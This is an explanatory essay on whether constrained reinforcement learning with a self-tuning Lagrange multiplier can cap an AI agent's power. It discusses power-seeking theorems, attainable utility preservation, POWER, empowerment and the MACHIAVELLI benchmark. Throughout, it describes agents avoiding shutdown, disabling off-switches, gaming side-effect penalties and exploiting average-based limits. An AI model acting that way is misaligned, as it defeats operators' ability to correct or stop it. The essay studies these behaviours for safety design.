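# Can the automatic penalty tuning of constrained reinforcement learning set limits on an AI system's power?

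## Why is it hard to choose a penalty on an AI system's power by hand?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, called a cost, and trains the system to collect as much reward as it can while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit. The cost might measure fuel burnt or collisions with a wall. In principle, it could also measure the system's own power, meaning its ability to affect what happens or to achieve many different goals.

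The simplest way to discourage power is to subtract a penalty for it from the AI system's reward, but choosing the size of that penalty by hand is hard.

In reinforcement learning, the system that learns is called the *agent*. At each step it is in a *state* (the position of every object in a room, say), picks an *action*, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, the set-up is called a Markov decision process. The agent tries to maximise its *discounted return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the r's are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

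The last term is the *Q-value*, Q(s, a), which is the discounted return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Every reward function has its own Q-values, even if the agent is not pursuing it. Q-values can therefore measure ability, since a high one means that the agent is well placed to achieve the corresponding goal, whether or not it ever tries.

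### Why limit power at all?

If an agent has a slightly wrong reward but little influence, it does little damage and people can correct it. If it has a great deal of influence, it may be able to stop them. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) starts from the premise that nobody knows how to align a very intelligent agent with human interests, and asks whether designers could still build agents that have limited impact and do not seek power. He acknowledges that the thesis contains no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

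The formal reason for expecting power-seeking comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which proves that optimal policies tend to keep options open in environments with certain symmetries. Suppose an agent can go left to a small room or right to a room that offers everything the small room does, under different labels, and something more. If an assignment of rewards makes going left strictly best, swapping the rewards between matching states in the two rooms makes going right best. So, of all the ways to shuffle the same rewards among the states, at least as many favour going right as going left. Shutdown does badly in a similar count when the agent maximises its average reward over the long run, because shutdown is one dead end and there are many other places to settle.

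The proofs cover optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, and Turner and colleagues concede that designers do not pick rewards blindly.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) says he thinks the theorems show much less than people have assumed. He points out that arguments for an AI catastrophe need agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, while the theorems show only that agents keep their options open and avoid shutdown. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents would enter it. So either the danger has an easy fix, or counting states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent will do.

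*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a sharper version of the second point. An agent maximises the values it has, and shuffled versions of those values don't affect its decisions. For example, a decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady at a kerb, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across.

This objection seems right as far as it goes, since predicting what a particular trained system will do requires knowing something about how people trained it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, which weakens any inference from optimal policies to trained ones. Still, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reformulates the idea for agents with any ranking of final outcomes and finds "at least an element of truth" in it. He adds that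 the idea may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

A designer can want a limit on power without settling this dispute, just as one can want a precaution against an event of unknown probability. But while the dispute is unsettled, it is unclear how much useful work is worth giving up for the limit, and a designer who sets a penalty on power has to put a number on that.

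### A penalty and a limit

Write w for the penalty weight and call it *fixed* when a person chooses it once. Write d for the limit. The *power cost* is whatever number the chosen measure of power assigns to the agent's behaviour. The two approaches are then:

- Penalty: maximise expected reward − w × expected power cost.
- Limit: maximise expected reward, subject to expected power cost ≤ d.

The weight w sets how many points of reward offset the penalty for one unit of power. The limit d is an amount of power, defined without reference to reward.

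Suppose an agent can follow one of two plans. The narrow plan earns a reward of 6 and has a power score of 2. The broad plan earns 10 and has a power score of 10, perhaps because the agent first gains control of a lot of equipment. Doing nothing scores 0 on both. The designer wants a power score of at most 4. The table shows the reward minus the penalty for several penalty weights. Its last column shows the broad plan for a more capable agent, which can use the same equipment to earn a reward of 40.

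| Weight w | Narrow plan (6 − 2w) | Broad plan (10 − 10w) | Broad plan, more capable agent (40 − 10w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 30 |
| 3.5 | −1 | −25 | 5 |
| 5 | −4 | −40 | −10 |

The first agent has a workable range of penalty weights. Below 0.5, it prefers the broad plan; between 0.5 and 3, it prefers the narrow one; and above 3, it does best by doing nothing. A designer who picks a weight of 1 gets the wanted behaviour.

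A weight that works can fail when the units of reward change. If someone records rewards in tenths of a point, so that the plans earn 60 and 100, the range of working weights moves to between 5 and 30, and a weight of 1 no longer restrains the system. The range also depends on the rewards and amounts of power in these two plans, so the designer has to search again for another task.

Capability is the worst of the three problems. The more capable agent takes the broad plan at every weight below 4 and stands idle at every weight above it, so no fixed weight makes it choose the narrow plan. Power lets it gain enough reward to outweigh a lighter penalty, and a penalty heavy enough to stop it also makes the narrow plan not worth doing. Thorstad calls the general pattern "rapid swamping": an agent values some goal so much that feasible amounts of it outweigh the disvalue of disempowering people.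 He doubts that anyone will deploy agents like that, but a fixed penalty on power still risks this pattern because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

A limit of 4 allows the same amount of power whatever the units or size of the reward. The first agent may always follow the narrow plan, or it may follow the broad plan in one run out of four and the narrow plan otherwise, which brings its average power to exactly 4. Raising the broad plan's reward from 10 to 40 gives the agent a stronger incentive to use its allowance but doesn't change the allowance. Someone still has to choose the limit, d, and it is only as meaningful as the measure of power it applies to.

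### What happened with a hand-set weight

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a penalty of this kind that researchers have actually built and tested. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed it to prevent harmful side effects, such as a factory robot breaking expensive equipment on its way to a goal. The agent has its main reward R and also a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals it might have had. The penalty on an action is the change it makes to the agent's ability to pursue those goals, compared with a *baseline action*, ∅, which is doing nothing:

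Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ is the Q-value for the i-th auxiliary goal. The absolute value bars make gains in ability count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted gains to count because an agent can gain ability by avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead its operators to switch it off, then hiding from them raises its ability relative to the baseline of doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize this.

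The size of a Q-value depends on arbitrary choices, so the formula divides by a scaling term, the total ability that the agent would have after doing nothing:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then trains on an adjusted reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − w × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

If the only auxiliary goal has a Q-value of 10 after doing nothing and 13 after some action, the ratio is 3/10, or 0.3. A weight of 0.67 then takes about 0.2 off the reward for that action.

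The scaling term removes the penalty's dependence on the units of the auxiliary rewards, because doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both the penalty and the scale, leaving their ratio unchanged. But the right weight still depends on the units of the main reward, R. Turner and colleagues prove that if the designer multiplies R by some constant, they must multiply the weight by the same constant to leave the best policy unchanged. They suggest that the weight loosely expresses the designer's beliefs about how far R might be wrong, which are hard to quantify.

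The test environments were small grids, each with at most a few dozen states. In one, called Options, the direct route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. In another, a person paces back and forth in the agent's way. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. By default, the penalty had a weight of 0.67 and used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary goals. With those settings, the agent reached the goal in both grids without the side effect. As few as five random goals were enough. An agent with no penalty pushed the crate into the corner and bumped into the person.

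In Options, the agent caused side effects again when the penalty's weight w was small, and it never reached the goal when w was above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can pursue nothing, so every auxiliary Q-value drops to zero. The penalty then equals the scaling term, and their ratio is exactly 1. The net reward for reaching the goal is therefore 1 − w, which is negative for any weight above 1, so the agent does better by staying away. The limit on the weight is 1 only because the goal's reward was 1, and it would have been 10 if the reward had been 10.

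A grid with an off-switch gave a more worrying result. The agent could reach the goal only by disabling the switch, which the designers wanted it to leave alone. The version of AUP that learned without a model of its surroundings left the switch alone only at weights above 1, and at those weights it finished nothing in the other grids. Disabling the switch mattered two steps later, so the penalty's one-step comparison missed most of the effect. In the paper's worked illustration, which uses the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, that comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model passed every test at a weight of 0.67. Solving the problem therefore required a better measure of the agent's effects, because changing the weight would not have worked.

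Turner and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty's weight, λ, by hand: "decrease λ until effective behavior is achieved". The designer starts with a weight so heavy that the agent does nothing useful, then lowers it a little at a time, retraining and checking the agent after each change, and stops at the first weight at which the agent does its job. Starting heavy is sensible because most of the failures along the way are failures to act, which are usually less harmful than pushing a crate into a corner.

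However, the stopping rule depends only on whether the agent is useful, so it can lead a designer to accept too high a power cost. In the example of the two plans, the designer starts at a weight of 5 and works down. The first agent stays idle until the weight drops below 3 and then takes up the narrow plan, which is the right place to stop. The more capable agent stays idle only until the weight drops below 4, and then takes up the broad plan. The designer sees a productive agent and stops there, even though the power cost is 10 and the wanted maximum is 4.

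Turner and colleagues set constrained methods aside because, they argued, designers cannot be assumed to know every relevant constraint. This objection is fair against a long list of forbidden side effects, but weaker against a single limit on a general measure such as AUP, if that measure can serve as a cost.

Moving to larger environments did not bring a more principled way of setting the weight. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a set of game levels with billions of states. The levels are built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The new formula averaged over the auxiliary goals and dropped the scaling term, so the old weight of 0.67 no longer applied. Instead, the weight rose linearly from 0.001 to 0.1 over 3.9 million training steps. This reversed the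 direction advised in 2019, because an agent under a heavy penalty from the start has no time to adapt its behaviour and ends up doing nothing.

Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on one kind of task and reused them on three others. On the first, the agent caused 27.8% of the side effects of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. On the others, the figures were 39%, 63% and roughly 75%. The tasks differ in many ways, so the spread can't be attributed to the weight alone, but these results don't support tuning the settings once and reusing them. When the researchers tried higher final weights on the first task, the agent grew more cautious at 0.5 and eventually stopped moving as the weight rose further.

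A person set the whole schedule in advance. The penalty weight rose with the number of training steps, regardless of how much the agent disturbed its environment.

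## How does a Lagrange multiplier set the penalty weight by itself?

A training program can adjust the penalty weight based on the agent's measured cost during training, rather than raise it on a timetable. It raises the weight while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. The weight is then called a *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ, after a standard technique for turning a problem with a limit into one without.

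### From a limit to a penalty

The problem with the limit is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. This is a Markov decision process in which every step produces a cost c as well as a reward r. Write J_R(π) for the expected discounted return of a policy π, and J_C(π) for its expected discounted cost, added up in the same way. The problem is then:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

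Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number and has no place for a limit. The *Lagrangian* combines the two quantities into one:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For any fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the policy that maximises L earns the most adjusted reward, r − λc. This is the penalised reward of the previous section with λ in place of w, and any standard algorithm can train on it. The remaining task is to find the right λ.

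For each λ, let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches, and let P* be the highest reward that any policy can earn within the limit. Then g(λ) is never below P*, because a policy within the limit has J_C − d at or below zero, and subtracting λ times that amount cannot lower its score. The lowest value of g is therefore the tightest estimate of P* that this method can give.

Each policy contributes one straight line to the graph of L against λ, and g follows whichever line is highest. The result is a bowl with no false bottoms, so small steps downhill lead to the lowest point. At any λ, the slope of g is d − J_C, where J_C is the cost of the best policy at that λ. A step downhill of size η is therefore:

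λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The maximum keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for incurring cost. Researchers call this update *dual ascent*. The name fits textbooks that state the original problem as a minimisation, where the same step moves up the dual function.

In the two-plan example, with d = 4, the lines are:

- Doing nothing: 0 − λ(0 − 4) = 4λ
- Narrow plan: 6 − λ(2 − 4) = 6 + 2λ
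- Broad plan: 10 − λ(10 − 4) = 10 − 6λ

From λ = 0 to λ = 0.5, the broad plan's line is highest, and g falls from 10 to 7. The broad plan's line meets the narrow plan's line at λ = 0.5, and g rises from there, so its lowest value is 7.

A reward of 7 is also achievable. Mixing one broad run with every three narrow ones uses exactly the allowed power of 4 and earns an average of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. No policy within the limit can earn more, because g is never below P*.

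### One training loop

In practice, a program repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of runs and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the costs to estimate J_C.
3. Update λ with the rule above.
4. Update the policy on the reward r − λc, using the new λ.

Implementations differ mainly in how much they train the policy between updates to λ. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, analyse a version that trains the policy until it is nearly optimal before updating λ again. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, update both in small steps, with much smaller steps for λ.

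The table follows the two-plan example with η = 0.02, starting from λ = 0 and assuming the agent always finds the plan with the highest penalised reward.

| Loop | λ | Plan followed | Power cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Broad | 10 | +0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | Broad | 10 | +0.12 |
| 3 | 0.24 | Broad | 10 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 0.36 | Broad | 10 | +0.12 |
| 5 | 0.48 | Broad | 10 | +0.12 |
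| 6 | 0.60 | Narrow | 2 | −0.04 |
| 7 | 0.56 | Narrow | 2 | −0.04 |
| 8 | 0.52 | Narrow | 2 | −0.04 |
| 9 | 0.48 | Broad | 10 | +0.12 |

From loop 5 onwards, the same four loops repeat forever. One in four follows the broad plan, so the average reward is 7 and the average power cost is 4, as in the best mixture. But λ keeps rising and falling, and the agent has a power cost of 10 in each of the first five loops, before the penalty is large enough to change its behaviour.

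No fixed weight could control the more capable agent, whose broad plan earns 40. For this agent, λ climbs to about 4, where the broad plan and doing nothing score the same. The best mixture follows the broad plan in 40% of runs and does nothing in the other 60%, for an average reward of 16 and an average power cost of 4, the limit. The agent never uses the narrow plan, because mixing it with the broad plan would earn only 14.5. The designer therefore gets the required average power cost without the modest behaviour that the narrow plan was supposed to represent.

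### λ as a price

At its resting value, λ equals the reward the agent loses for each unit by which the designer tightens the limit. Suppose the limit in the example drops from 4 to 3. The agent can now follow the broad plan in only one run out of eight, and its best average reward falls from 7 to 6.5, so λ is 0.5.

How much reward an agent loses per unit of tightening depends on how tight the limit already is. As the limit drops from 10 to 2, the first agent loses half a point per unit. Below 2, it must start replacing the narrow plan with doing nothing, and it loses 3 points per unit. Paternain and colleagues prove that in a CMDP, each further unit of tightening reduces reward by at least as much as the one before.

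If the limit is above 10, even the broad plan stays under it. The limit does not *bind*, and tightening it slightly does not reduce the achievable reward, so the optimal λ is zero. The update reaches the same value because J_C − d is negative in every loop, so λ falls to zero and stays there.

λ therefore measures how much reward an agent could gain from a little more power. It settles near 0.5 for the first agent and near 4 for the more capable one. If λ rises from one version of a system to the next while the task, the limit and the units stay the same, the designer can conclude that the incentive to exceed the limit has grown.

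### What the guarantees require

The rule can succeed only if some policy meets the limit. If none does, J_C − d is positive in every loop and λ rises without end. Many proofs require a policy whose cost is strictly below d, a slightly stronger requirement called *Slater's condition*. Doing nothing satisfies this condition in the example, and would also satisfy it under AUP, where doing nothing always has a cost of 0.

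Under Slater's condition, and with bounded rewards and costs, Paternain and colleagues prove that the lowest value of g equals P*. The difference between the two, called the *duality gap*, is therefore zero for a CMDP, even though the reward can rise and fall in complicated ways as a policy changes. Their proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies lie any chosen fraction of the way between theirs, so its reward and costs lie the same fraction of the way between theirs too. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had shown that there is no gap between a pair of linear programs for the same kind of problem, under conditions on how the process moves between states. One example is that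 the process is transient, which roughly means that it doesn't keep returning to the same states for ever.

The policies must be free to randomise. If the designer in the two-plan example insists on a single plan, the best one within the limit is the narrow plan, with a reward of 6. The lowest point of g is still 7, which is 1 too high, so λ no longer leads to the right answer. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, gives an example in which randomising matters even more. An agent starts in a left or a right state. Moving from left to right earns a point of reward but loses a point on a second score, which must average at least zero. Starting on the right earns a point on both. If the agent starts on the left in 80% of runs, its best policy is to stay there with probability 0.75, which earns 0.4 on average. The best policy without randomness is always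 to stay, which earns 0.2.

An optimal policy needs very little randomness to meet its limits. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996), a problem with M limits has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) shows similarly that, for long-run averages, K limits require randomising in at most K states. A single limit on power would therefore require a weighted coin toss in at most one state. But *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* acknowledges that it can be hard to persuade people to accept randomisation where they expect accountability. An operator may reasonably object, for example, to a system that tosses a coin to decide whether to take control of more equipment.

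Training the final agent with λ frozen at the value the rule finds may not keep the agent within the limit. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls the assumption that it will the "scalarization fallacy". At λ = 0.5, the narrow plan scores 6 − 1 = 5 and the broad plan scores 10 − 5 = 5. The agent is indifferent, so it might follow the broad plan every time without lowering its score. The blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well, but only random play remains safe if the opponent can respond. In the CMDP, λ responds by rising whenever the agent chooses the broad plan too often.

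Tessler and colleagues also assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, with its step size shrinking towards zero relative to the policy's, so the policy can learn as if λ were constant. They further assume that if no small change to a policy would reduce its cost, the policy already meets the limit, so gradual learning cannot get stuck above it. Their example is a robot with a limit on motor force, which can always comply by using no force. For a limit on power, the equivalent would be doing nothing, provided that gradual learning can reach that behaviour from any policy.

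Under these assumptions, they prove that training converges to a policy that meets the limit, though not necessarily to the best one. They acknowledge that training may settle above the limit if it can get stuck there. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that because the multiplier changes slowly, many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

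Paternain and colleagues assume instead that for every λ the algorithm finds a policy whose score is within some small amount δ of the best possible. They show that λ reaches a region where g is close to P*. How close depends on δ, on the step size η and on how well the policy's neural network can represent the behaviour required. The number of updates is at most (λ₀ − λ*)² / (2ηε), where λ₀ is the starting value of λ, λ* is its value at the lowest point of g, and ε is an extra error that the designer will tolerate. A smaller η gives a more accurate result but takes longer.

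Paternain and colleagues tested the method in a grid where an agent could reach its goal by a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the program computed the exact best policy for each λ, the duality gap effectively vanished. When it took a single small learning step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases. This setup is much simpler than a large neural network, and the researchers admit that networks used in practice often output just an average action, sometimes with a spread around it. Such a network may be unable to represent a choice between two very different plans.

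Even when every condition holds, the final policy may be a poor one. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that if λ keeps updating, the agent's long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one and its average reward is close to the best possible. But they stress that a designer can't stop at some loop and assume the current policy is near-optimal. In the table, stopping at loop 8 yields an agent that follows the narrow plan, but stopping one loop later yields an agent with a power cost of 10.

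Their solution is to give the policy λ as an extra input, train it on many values of λ, and keep updating λ after deployment. The guarantee then covers the agent's behavior over time. Limiting power this way would require measuring the system's power for as long as it operates, and accepting that the agent will sometimes deliberately exceed the limit because it was under it earlier.

### What the rule automates

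The rule sets the penalty weight automatically, and Tessler and colleagues show how much work that can save. They trained six simulated robots to move while keeping their average torque, the turning force of their motors, below 25%. They compared several fixed weights with a learned λ. The table gives the final torque and reward for no penalty, a fixed weight of 0.1, and the learned λ.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Learned λ |
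|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 26%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

The fixed weight left the swimmer and the humanoid over the limit, but it was so heavy for the half-cheetah that the robot earned no reward. The learned λ brought all six robots to or near the limit, though three ended slightly over it.

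The walker's results are a reason to be cautious about relying on the theory. With no penalty, its torque finished at 24.6%, so the limit barely mattered, and in theory λ should have ended near zero with almost no loss of reward. Instead, training with the learned λ yielded less than a fifth of the unpenalised reward. Torque may have exceeded the limit earlier in training, and the penalty may then have pushed the policy into poor behaviour that later training never corrected.

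The rule also adjusts to the units of reward. If someone records the two plans' rewards as 60 and 100, the right multiplier becomes 5, and the update still reaches it. Tessler and colleagues call their method "reward agnostic" for this reason. The description fits the value where λ should settle, but not how quickly λ gets there. With η still at 0.02, λ rises by only 0.12 per loop, and the agent follows the broad plan for 42 loops instead of 5. The designer no longer has to guess the weight but still has to choose a step size that suits the rewards. Stooke and colleagues later added a separate technique that makes training less sensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost.

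### What the rule leaves to people

People still have to choose the limit. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, argue that this is often more intuitive than choosing a weight, since an engineer can more easily name a minimum speed or a maximum energy use for a walking robot than say how much extra energy a given gain in speed is worth. The argument works for speed and energy because engineers already know what those numbers mean, but nobody has comparable experience with a power score of 4.

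The limit also applies to the average across runs. In the best mixture, a quarter of the runs have a power cost of 10, two and a half times the limit, and the lower costs of the other runs offset them. Averaging would be acceptable if harm rose in proportion to power, but not if a power cost of 10 is enough to disable an off-switch, because caution in other runs doesn't undo that harm.

Averaging also makes the limit's effect depend on which tasks the agent faces. Suppose harmless tasks with a power cost of 0 replace half of its runs. An overall average of 4 now allows an average of 8 in the remaining runs, so the agent can follow the broad plan in three-quarters of them instead of a quarter. The agent has become much more dangerous on the tasks that matter, even though d is unchanged.

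Bohez and colleagues recognise that an agent can meet a limit on average and still break it at particular moments. They train a neural network to produce a separate multiplier for each state, so that the limit applies in every state the agent visits. They warn that such a limit may be impossible to meet in some states. In the two-plan example, a limit on every run would rule out the broad plan and leave only the narrow plan, whose reward of 6 is one point less than the mixture's.

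People must also supply the cost itself. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume that the measured cost is right on average. If the limit is 4 and every measurement is 1 too low, the agent's true average power cost settles at 5. Adjusting λ cannot correct the error, because the update uses no other information about the agent's power.

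## Can power be written as a cost that a multiplier can act on?

The update for λ receives a single number for power, and the theory behind it covers only costs of a certain form. A standard CMDP cost meets four requirements:

- It depends only on the current state and action.
- It adds up over time, so the cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its steps.
- It is bounded, meaning that no step can cost more than some known amount.
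- It stays fixed while the policy learns.

The proof by Paternain and colleagues that the duality gap is zero relies on costs that are assigned to states and actions and summed over time. Bounding the cost keeps a single extreme reading from moving λ far from where it should be. If the cost of the same behaviour changes during training, the lines that determine the best λ also shift, and λ has to adjust again.

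### POWER

Turner and colleagues needed a formal measure of power for their theorems, and they write it in capitals. They draw many reward functions R from some distribution, work out how well the best policy for each would do from a state s, and take the average:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s) is the highest expected discounted return that any policy can achieve from s when the reward is R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot influence. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

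Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

POWER depends only on the state and can't exceed the average of the highest available reward. It stays fixed during training because it is calculated from optimal policies, not the agent's own. Its weaknesses as a cost for a multiplier come from what it measures.

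A state's POWER depends heavily on which reward functions the designer includes in the distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that if those functions reward only the shutdown state, that state has the highest POWER. This is the formal version of Tarsney's worry that one often can't rank options by power without knowing the goals.

POWER also barely distinguishes having control from being able to take it. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move in one step from either of two states to the other, the POWER of those states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. If an agent can enter or leave a control room in one step, it therefore has almost the same POWER outside as inside, and a limit on POWER gives it almost no reason to stay outside.

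### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure from information theory. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. This capacity is the largest number of bits that the readings can reveal about the actions (their *mutual information*), over every way of choosing the actions at random. Without noise, according to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings that the agent can bring about, so an agent that can bring about eight has 3 bits of empowerment.

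Empowerment depends on the current state but not on the agent's policy, and it has a natural upper bound. With 10 actions and three steps, there are only 1,000 action sequences, so empowerment cannot exceed about 10 bits. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so exact calculation soon becomes infeasible. Some methods therefore consider only a selected subset of sequences.

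Empowerment does not change when a designer adds duplicate actions, which answers the simplest form of the objection that it depends on how the agent's actions are encoded. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 do the same thing and one does something else. If it picks all of them equally often, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, because it so rarely picks the one that differs. Empowerment is 1 bit, since the maximisation can give each of the two outcomes a probability of one half. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives this as a reason to use channel capacity, because large numbers of equivalent actions distort a measure that assumes uniform choice.

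The objection does hold for other choices, such as what counts as a single action. A software agent that types one of 64 characters at each step has at most 6 bits of empowerment per step, while one that runs one of 1,024 programs can have 10. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes this dependence explicit. It defines empowerment for a given starting state, number of steps and map from states to outputs, and counts only the action sequences that fit the agent's initial budget. The analysis in *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) implies that finer sensing can also raise empowerment when it is measured from the agent's observations, even if the agent can reach no new states of the world, so fitting a better camera could push an agent over its limit.

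Turner and colleagues add that the number of steps, or horizon, is arbitrary. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows. A limit in bits is meaningful only if the designer also fixes the actions, the sensors and the horizon.

### The AUP penalty and the MACHIAVELLI score

The AUP penalty compares the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals after an action with its ability after doing nothing. It is closer to a standard cost because it is defined for each state and action. If the auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, no Q-value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the unscaled penalty is also bounded. The scaled penalty divides the difference by the agent's ability after doing nothing, so it has no such bound. For example, if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, that ability might be 0.1, compared with 10 after an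 action that avoids shutdown. The scaled penalty would then be 99. Such an action should have a high cost, but a few values this large could dominate the average that sets λ.

In the model-free version of AUP, an action's penalty changes during training because the agent learns its auxiliary Q-values at the same time as its policy. If every Q-value starts at zero, even drastic actions initially have a penalty of zero. The measured penalty may also depend on λ, because a heavily penalised agent explores less and learns less about what it could do elsewhere.

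Turner designed AUP in the hope that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the right one. This aim differs slightly from limiting power. AUP penalizes losses of ability as much as gains, so an agent that takes control of some equipment and later hands it back is penalized twice.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a set of 134 text-based games about ethical choices, defines its power score as a sum. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as covering four sources of power: physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being, and social influence. Each scenario is annotated with a number for each source, and the score is the total of these numbers over a playthrough, averaged across playthroughs.

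This score fits the CMDP best of the four. There are finitely many annotations, so there is a largest one, and they don't change as the agent learns. But the score fits because every scenario was labeled in advance, and nobody has such labels for an AI system working outside a game. Adding the four sources also assumes an exchange rate between energy, money and influence.

| Measure | Depends on state and action | Bounded | Fixed during learning | Meaning of the sum over a run |
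|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | Yes, state only | Yes | Yes | Power held, counted again at every step |
| Empowerment | Yes, state only | Yes, for a fixed horizon | Yes, if exact | Bits of influence held, counted again at every step |
| AUP penalty | Yes | Only if unscaled | No, if learned alongside the policy | Total change in ability, up or down |
| MACHIAVELLI score | Yes, through labels | Yes | Yes | Total of the labels, so a longer game can score more |

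### Stocks and flows

A CMDP sums a cost over steps, which suits a *flow*, such as fuel burnt at each step. Power is usually a *stock*, like money in a bank account. If an agent holds the same amount of power for ten steps, the sum counts that power ten times, even though the agent has not become more powerful.

Suppose the scores in the two-plan example are levels of power, and that the narrow plan holds its 2 for ten steps while the broad plan holds its 10 for only one. The sums are 20 and 10, so the narrow plan looks twice as costly. Discounting with γ = 0.9 doesn't fix this, because the narrow plan still costs 13 and the broad plan at most 10. Discounting also favors delay, because an agent that waits ten steps before taking its power of 10 has a discounted cost of only 3.5, which is under the limit of 4.

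Penalizing the same change repeatedly can also cause bad behaviour. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. At every step, the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted and the vase broke. The agent therefore keeps being penalized for saving the vase, and it can stop this by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, as AUP does, so the agent is penalized only once for each change.

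For a limit on peak power, a designer can add a running maximum to the state. Let p(s) be the agent's power in state s, and let m be the highest power it has had so far in the run, starting at 0. After each step to a new state s′, the program updates the maximum and charges only for the increase:

m′ = max(m, p(s′)), with cost c = m′ − m

If the agent's power goes 0, 2, 1, 10, 10, 3, the costs are 2, 0, 8, 0 and 0, which add up to the peak of 10. The cost now depends on the enlarged state and action, and it adds up over time, so the usual theory applies. If only the final amount of power matters, the cost can instead be p(s′) − p(s), which is negative when the agent gives power back. That would be a poor choice if the agent could use its power to disable an off-switch before giving that power back.

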